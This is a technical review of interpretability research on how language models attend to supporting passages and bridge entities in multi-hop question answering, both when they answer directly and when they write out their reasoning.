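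This is probably because the model links each bridge entity to the words that describe it. In the example, the words "the author of Princeps Pastorum" come before "die". By the end of the question, the model's representations of these words may already contain information about John XXIII, so the last token can get it from them instead of from the passage. A researcher who adds up attention by passage would then see little attention to the passage about the encyclical, even though the answer depends on it.

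This could also help explain why, in Huang and colleagues' experiments, removing the first-hop document greatly lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy on two-hop questions but barely changed the attention from the answer to the last-hop document. If the model normally identifies the bridge entity while processing the question, we shouldn't expect to see the effect in the attention from the answer tokens.

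Taking the highest score over many words gives the right entity more chances to score well, but it does the same for every other candidate. A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues selected the eight heads for high scores at any word of the question, and other heads may be better at finding later bridges from the last token. The low figures for the addressing heads therefore don't show that the last token ignores later bridges altogether.

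Liu and colleagues got similar results with HyperAddress, a retrieval system that uses the heads' scores to decide which passages to look for next. On four-hop MuSiQue questions, it placed 57.9% of the gold passages in its top five when it used every word and 53.0% when it used only the last token. On two-hop questions, the difference was just 0.6 points.

The logit-contribution method of Gema and colleagues favours attention heads that directly raise the probability of the answer. On four-hop questions, heads selected this way found only 47.8% of the gold passages, the same share the system found without using the model's attention. This supports the idea that finding a bridge entity and producing an answer depend on different heads.

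The model may begin connecting the passages before the addressing heads act. When Liu and colleagues processed each passage separately and then combined the results, the heads became much worse at identifying the right entity. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right entity always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, fell from 0.734 to 0.512, compared with 0.169 for chance. The question comes after the passages, so the passages' tokens can't attend to it in either case. Separate processing does remove attention from one passage to another, which suggests that information exchanged between passages helps the heads. But it also puts the model in an unusual state, which could account for part of the drop.

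The evidence is also incomplete for questions with several bridges. In three-hop questions, the second bridge had the highest score at the words describing it 64.0% of the time, compared with 34.0% by chance. For the third bridge of four-hop questions, the figures were 53.5% and 23.0%. The model could get some of these results by matching only part of a description. In a question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, for example, a head could link the word "currency" to the pound sterling without first identifying Belfast. Liu and colleagues ran their ablations only on questions with a single bridge, so they did not test whether the model needs the first bridge to find the second.

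The same selection method also picked heads in the middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and those heads' scores improved retrieval by similar amounts. The ablation results are only for Qwen3-4B.

### Do models resolve hops in layer order?

In the three-layer transformer, the bridge entity has to reach the query before the answer does, because layer 3 uses the bridge retrieved by layer 2 to find the answer. Several studies describe a similar order when models answer questions from parametric knowledge, without passages. *Layer-Order Inversion* calls this the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis, which predicts that a model computes the first bridge entity in earlier layers than the second, and the answer last.

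*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) supports this view with models trained on questions of up to four hops. Probes for each hop suggest that the models look up the bridge entities one after another through the layers. The paper also tests whether the bridge entities affect the answer by replacing a hidden state with the corresponding one from a question that differs in only one entity of the chain, then measuring how much the probability of the right answer changes.

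*CaKE* (2025) reports a more direct intervention, made inside Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Replacing the bridge entity's representation with another entity's changed the answer to match the new entity more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the models used the bridge entity, at least on the two-hop questions in this test.

In a question about the capital of Rod Laver's country, the bridge is "Australia". *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) looks for the attention heads that carry such a bridge to the answer. It selects heads that matter when the model has to infer the bridge but not when the question gives it, much like the comparison of described and named bridges in Qwen3-4B. It also inserts a head's output into another prompt to check whether the model then writes "Australia". This check is fairly lenient, because a head passes if this works in a single trial.

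Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that this order holds in general. (They are not the group that found the addressing heads.) They gave GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B questions of two to four hops from the MQuAKE dataset, and focused on cases in which a model correctly answered both the whole question and each of its single-hop parts.

They used a method called Patchscopes, which inserts the hidden state of one token into a separate prompt of short descriptions of people, places and companies. If the model generated the name of an entity from the chain when continuing that prompt, they counted the entity as decodable from that token and layer. The table shows the average earliest layer at which the first bridge entity was decodable from the subject of the question, and the average earliest layer at which the answer was decodable from the question's last token.

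| Model | Entity | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | First bridge | 4.35 | 3.60 | 5.37 |
| GPT-J-6B | Answer | 8.38 | 5.05 | 9.47 |
| Llama3-8B | First bridge | 4.61 | 4.08 | 5.61 |
| Llama3-8B | Answer | 10.11 | 4.64 | 4.24 |

The answer appeared in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity only for Llama3-8B on four-hop questions, with a gap of 1.4 layers. Some of that gap may be noise, because Patchscopes can produce random text from early layers that happens to include a common answer, such as a country. Keeping only the tenth of the outputs most similar to the question reduced the gap to 0.2 or 0.8 layers, depending on the filter.

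Individual questions provide stronger evidence. In Llama3-8B, the answer was decodable before the first bridge in 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions. These percentages exclude questions in which one of the two entities was never decodable (more than half of the correctly answered two-hop and four-hop questions), but they are too high to dismiss as a few unusual cases.

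At the last token of Llama3-8B's four-hop questions, the first bridge became decodable at layer 19.4 on average, the second at 13.2, the third at 6.1 and the answer at 4.2. This reversed order is partly expected if models identify bridges at the words that describe them, because a last token that receives the result from earlier words doesn't need to contain each bridge in turn. The comparison with the first bridge at the subject token is therefore the fairer test.

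*Layer-Order Inversion* explains the early answers as direct recall. A question about the official language of the country where an author was born could make "English" more likely before the model has identified the country, because the words often occur together. On this account, early layers recall many associated facts at once, and attention in later layers selects the relevant ones. Step-by-step reasoning is still often the main route to the answer, but not the only one.

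A model may not use an answer that can be decoded early. The experiments tested this by replacing individual hidden states with states from a run in which noise had disrupted the subject of the question. In GPT-J-6B, replacing states in the early layers near the end of the question affected the answer more than replacing them at the subject. In Llama3-8B, the effect near the end was much weaker than at the subject. The early answer therefore seems to matter least in Llama3-8B, the only model in which it came before the first bridge entity on average.

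All of this evidence concerns parametric knowledge. The questions came without passages, so there was no attention to supporting facts to measure. The small transformer tested by Guo and colleagues couldn't use this kind of direct recall, because the entities had new labels in every input. The inversions therefore don't contradict the sequential query in that model.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives another reason to treat the two cases separately. After learning invented facts from separate training documents, models could recall each fact perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them without writing out their reasoning. They succeeded when both facts were in the same prompt or the same training document. They could also combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training, so the failure does not apply to all parametric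 knowledge.

It is still unclear whether models resolve hops in layer order when they read the facts in a prompt. The addressing heads in Qwen3-4B span only layers 18 to 22, and Liu and colleagues do not report whether the heads that find later bridges are in later layers. On MuSiQue, direct recall could also interfere, because the passages are about real people and places. A model might associate Belfast with the pound sterling from training, so the answer could become decodable early even if the model also follows the chain in the text.

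## Attention while the model writes out its reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can put the bridge entity into the text. For the Mother Love Bone question, it might write that Andrew Wood died just before "Apple" came out, then that Wood had earlier sung in Malfunkshun, and finally answer "Malfunkshun".

Writing out the bridge entity's name makes the second step easier. The name comes after both paragraphs, so its tokens can attend to either one, whatever their order. The name also passes through all the layers, so even a bridge entity that the model identified only in a late layer is available from the first layer on. For facts recalled from training, Liu and colleagues similarly suggest in *Layer-Order Inversion* that writing out the bridge entity makes the model more likely to recall the next fact at later tokens.

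A model that writes out its reasoning can read the supporting facts at different times. It may attend to one paragraph when it writes "Andrew Wood" and to the other when it first writes "Malfunkshun". When it repeats "Malfunkshun" as the final answer, it can copy the name from its own text. The IC score at the answer could then be close to zero for both paragraphs, even though the model used both.

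Liu and colleagues found that the addressing heads in Qwen3-4B link descriptions to entities before the model writes anything, so the written bridge entity may only repeat a connection the model had already made. But the written steps seem to rely on the passages. When Huang and colleagues removed the first-hop document, the chain-of-thought setup lost the largest share of its accuracy on two-hop questions.

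### Answers that depend on the written text

A counting task shows that an answer can depend on what the model has already written. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered short records about cities through texts of about 10,000 tokens and had Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B count them. Some heads spread their attention over most of the records when the models answered immediately. When the models listed the records first, some heads attended mainly to the next record to list. In one example, about 90% of the attention a head gave to records went to the next one at each of three successive steps.

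Shan and colleagues then kept the finished list fixed. Before the model gave its total, they set its internal vectors to zero for either the original records or the list.

| Vectors set to zero | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Gemma-4-E4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 70% |
| Records in the prompt | 97% | 70% |
| The model's own list | 1% | 15% |

The models needed the records to write the list, but not to answer once the list was written. Switching off the heads that find the next record raised the rate of failing to list it by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Switching off random heads in the same layers raised it by 10 and 6.7 points.

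Counting is not a multi-hop task, because a model can find each record without the others, but one of the experiments comes closer to testing a connection between steps. Shan and colleagues replaced the hidden states of one listed item with those of the next, for example the third item's with the fourth's. The model then usually skipped a record and listed the fifth one next (24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma, compared with 0 and 2 without the change). The record the model retrieves next therefore depends on its internal state at the item it has just written. An equivalent test for the Mother Love Bone question would replace "Andrew Wood" in the written reasoning with another musician and check whether the model then names that musician's band.

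Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) compared attention with influence on the answer in *Counting on Thinking*. Their models saw a series of letters, one at a time, and had to say which of two letters appeared more often. Without written reasoning, the answer depended mostly on the last few letters. When the models reasoned in writing, every position mattered almost equally, but the final answer's attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last ones. In the examples the researchers inspected, the models recounted the letters in writing, and the answer attended partly to those written counts.

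### Heads that read earlier reasoning steps

Some heads seem to specialise in this kind of reading. Nie, Ding and colleagues (*ATTNPO*, 2026) looked for them in two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B, which write out long reasoning about a maths problem and then a short solution. Three other language models labelled each reasoning step as essential or redundant, and Nie and colleagues kept only the labels that all three agreed on. For each head, they divided the total attention from the solution to a step by the step's length.

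Most heads distinguished the two kinds of step no better than chance. The best head, however, scored the essential step higher than the redundant one in 95% of pairs in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. Nie and colleagues call such heads Key-Focus Heads.

Copying could explain much of this. The solution repeats the essential steps and leaves out the redundant ones, so a head that attends to earlier occurrences of the same text would score well. The high-scoring steps do matter on harder problems, where deleting the top-scoring 30% of steps before the model wrote its solution lowered its success rate, while deleting the lowest-scoring 30% made little difference. But the high-scoring steps may include the one that states the answer, so this test doesn't show that the model combined several steps.

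Distance may weaken a model's use of its earlier reasoning. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) reports that attention scores from the answer to key written insights fall with distance, by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B but only 3.3% in Gemma-4-31B. These scores are taken before the softmax, so the fall isn't just the result of more tokens sharing a fixed total. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compares correct and wrong reasoning on the same prompts by estimating how much each step depends on earlier ones. Links to the question and earlier steps remained visible in correct reasoning, while in wrong reasoning the model relied mainly on what it had just written.

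*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning steps past a certain point have a negligible or even harmful effect on the answer. On PrOntoQA, a set of deduction problems, that point came between step 11 and step 16 of 16. Attention to a late step is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on it.

### Attention to supporting facts during generation

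If the model attends mostly to its own text when it gives the final answer, researchers need to measure attention to the supporting facts earlier, while the model is writing out its reasoning. Lin and colleagues measured this on HotpotQA with their sink-corrected score. The heads that attended most to the supporting facts kept changing, and none stayed dominant throughout.

A simpler task, copying a random code from a long text, allowed a more precise measurement of how the set of active attention heads changes from token to token. Llama 3.1 8B used about 13 heads at a time, but 238 of its 1,024 heads took part at some point. Of the heads active at either of two successive tokens, only about 28% were active at both.

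To test whether the model needs the heads that are active at a given moment, Lin and colleagues did the following for every token:

1. Run the model normally and discard the token it produces.
2. Find the heads whose score for the supporting facts is above a threshold.
3. Switch off those heads and generate the token again.

For comparison, they switched off the same average number of heads, either from a fixed set with the highest scores overall or at random. On HotpotQA, F1 fell far more when they switched off the heads active at each step. (The paper plots these F1 scores without listing them.)

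This comparison favours the changing heads. A head from the fixed set may be idle at a particular token, so switching it off does nothing, while the changing set always consists of heads that are attending to the supporting facts. The result is good evidence that the model needs what those heads read at that moment, but not that different heads handle different hops, because the score adds up attention to all the supporting facts. A change of heads could mark the move from Andrew Wood to his band, or just the move from one word to the next. The paper also doesn't give its HotpotQA prompt, so it is unclear whether the models wrote out their reasoning or only a short answer.

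In a case study, Lin and colleagues used attention heads to retrieve text. The model wrote without seeing the passages until an algorithm flagged a likely error in a sentence. Five attention heads then determined which parts of the passages to reveal, and the model rewrote the sentence. The set of heads varied, and a probe chose it based on the model's current hidden state. The table gives the F1 on HotpotQA.

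| Model | Changing heads | Fixed heads | Random heads, redrawn each time | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.510 | 0.367 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.314 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.358 | 0.343 | 0.280 | 0.296 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.384 | 0.379 | 0.376 | 0.275 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.269 | 0.251 | 0.109 | 0.233 |

Llama 3.2 3B did better with fixed heads. Lin and colleagues suggest that each of its heads may have to serve several functions, since it has the fewest heads of the five models. The advantage of changing heads is also unreliable in other models. In Llama 2 13B, random heads did almost as well as changing heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, using ten heads instead of five reduced F1 to 0.388 for changing heads and 0.377 for fixed heads, about the same as the 0.381 for ten random heads.

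### The right fact at the right step

A fixed set of heads can still follow a chain of facts. In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a long list of links between points and had them write out the path from one point to another. Each link in the path ends where the next begins, much as a bridge entity connects two facts. With longer lists, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on single steps fell from over 90% to about 20%. Yet at the second step of the path, a fixed set of heads still usually ranked the correct link among the top 5%.

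This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding, because different heads in a fixed group can attend to the right link at different times while the group's average attention still favors it. The correct link's ranking stayed high even as total attention to it fell sharply, along with accuracy, so these heads can pick out the right fact while the model takes the wrong step.

Ye and colleagues then used the heads to select tokens at each step and strengthened every head's attention to those tokens. With 16,000 tokens of context, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 19% to 33%. It reached only 23% when they kept strengthening attention to the tokens selected at the start, and 20% when they used random heads to select tokens. The model therefore benefits from attending to different facts as it writes. On HotpotQA, where the models answered directly with 128,000 tokens of context, the method raised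 Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46% to 52%. Sharpening all attention equally raised it to 51%, so selecting tokens added little on this task.

Sometimes a model attends to a fact but never writes it down. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the text states that Nancy is 92 and that Quinn is 77 years younger. Asked for Quinn's age, a model wrote that it didn't know Nancy's. In a failure of this type, the model attended to both facts while writing the first words of its reasoning, but the reasoning mentioned only one.

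Zhang and colleagues used the attention from the written reasoning to select ten facts, repeated them before the question, and had the model answer again. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score across context lengths from 53 to 63 on MuSiQue, but only from 70 to 71 on HotpotQA.

Much of the benefit may not depend on the reasoning. On questions like the one about Quinn, the method raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 47 to 74. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with 150 random words and used their attention instead, the score still reached 65. The model's representations of random words that follow a question can contain information about it, so attention from those words can be higher on relevant facts even when the text contains no reasoning.

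Research on images also supports measuring attention during the reasoning. *Don't Blink* (2026) reports that attention to the marked evidence in an image fell by 53.3% to 90.8% as models reasoned. The difference between right and wrong answers usually appeared before the final answer, so a measurement at the end could miss it.

### Instructions that point to documents

Another way to test whether attention limits multi-hop answers is to tell the model where to look. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* does this with 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions and 402 questions from NeoQA, a dataset about invented news events. Each context has 18 documents, two of them gold, in three blocks of six. An added instruction tells the model that the answer is in two documents, identified by number, and that it should mainly use those.

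Without the instruction, accuracy on MuSiQue depended much more on which blocks held the gold documents than on how far apart they were within a block. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly when both documents were in the first block and 18.7% when both were in the middle one. With one document in each of these blocks, it answered 21.5% correctly, below the 24.2% average of the other two scores. The paper calls this the weakest link effect, because accuracy falls toward the level of the least visible fact.

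The design may exaggerate the effect. One gold document was always the very first document when both were in the first block, but in only some runs when they were in different blocks. The paper reports little effect of position within a block on MuSiQue, but its results for one type of 2WikiMultiHopQA question show a large one. On those questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.6% with both documents in the first block and 24.8% with both in the middle. It scored 33.7% with one at the start of each block, and fell to 24.6% only when each was the last in its block. When the gold documents came first in their blocks, all five models scored above the average for the two blocks, so a badly placed fact does not always limit the score to that of the weaker block.

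Correct directions improved accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.83 to 11.49 percentage points when both gold documents were in the last block, and by up to 12.12 points when they were in the middle block. An additional test examined the effect of wrong directions on Qwen2.5-32B, using 600 MuSiQue questions with one gold document in the first block and the other in the middle block.

| Documents named in the instruction | Accuracy |
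|---|---|
| No instruction | 30.5% |
| Both gold documents | 46.7% |
| One gold document and one distractor | 35.8% |
| Two distractors | 14.0% |

Misleading directions did little harm on NeoQA. The paper's explanation is that a model can find NeoQA's facts separately, whereas it needs MuSiQue's first fact to find the rest. The paper also acknowledges that NeoQA is multiple choice, and that the options may help a model find the right passage.

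An instruction is an indirect way to change attention. It also identifies the other 16 documents as irrelevant, which makes the question easier even if the model had already located the right ones. The paper therefore treats the gains as an upper limit on the improvement from better recognition of the evidence.

The paper measures attention only for Qwen2.5-7B, and only at the first token of the answer. When the instruction gave correct directions, attention shifted toward the gold documents, mainly in the deeper layers. Each average covers 100 questions that the model answered correctly with the instruction, with preference given to questions it had answered incorrectly without the instruction. The measurements can't show whether attention also shifted when the instruction failed to help, or whether the shift caused the correct answers.

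Misleading directions affected Qwen3-8B much less when it reasoned before answering, though it wrote about six times as much text on NeoQA. The paper concludes that this thinking mode matches the model's accuracy with only the gold documents. That seems to hold for NeoQA, but the paper's appendix contradicts it for MuSiQue, where distractors lowered accuracy in thinking mode too. Correct directions still added 2.6 to 5.3 points on MuSiQue, so written reasoning had not fully solved the problem of finding the evidence. The paper does not measure attention in thinking mode, so it is unknown whether the model attended more to the gold documents or made better use of the same attention.
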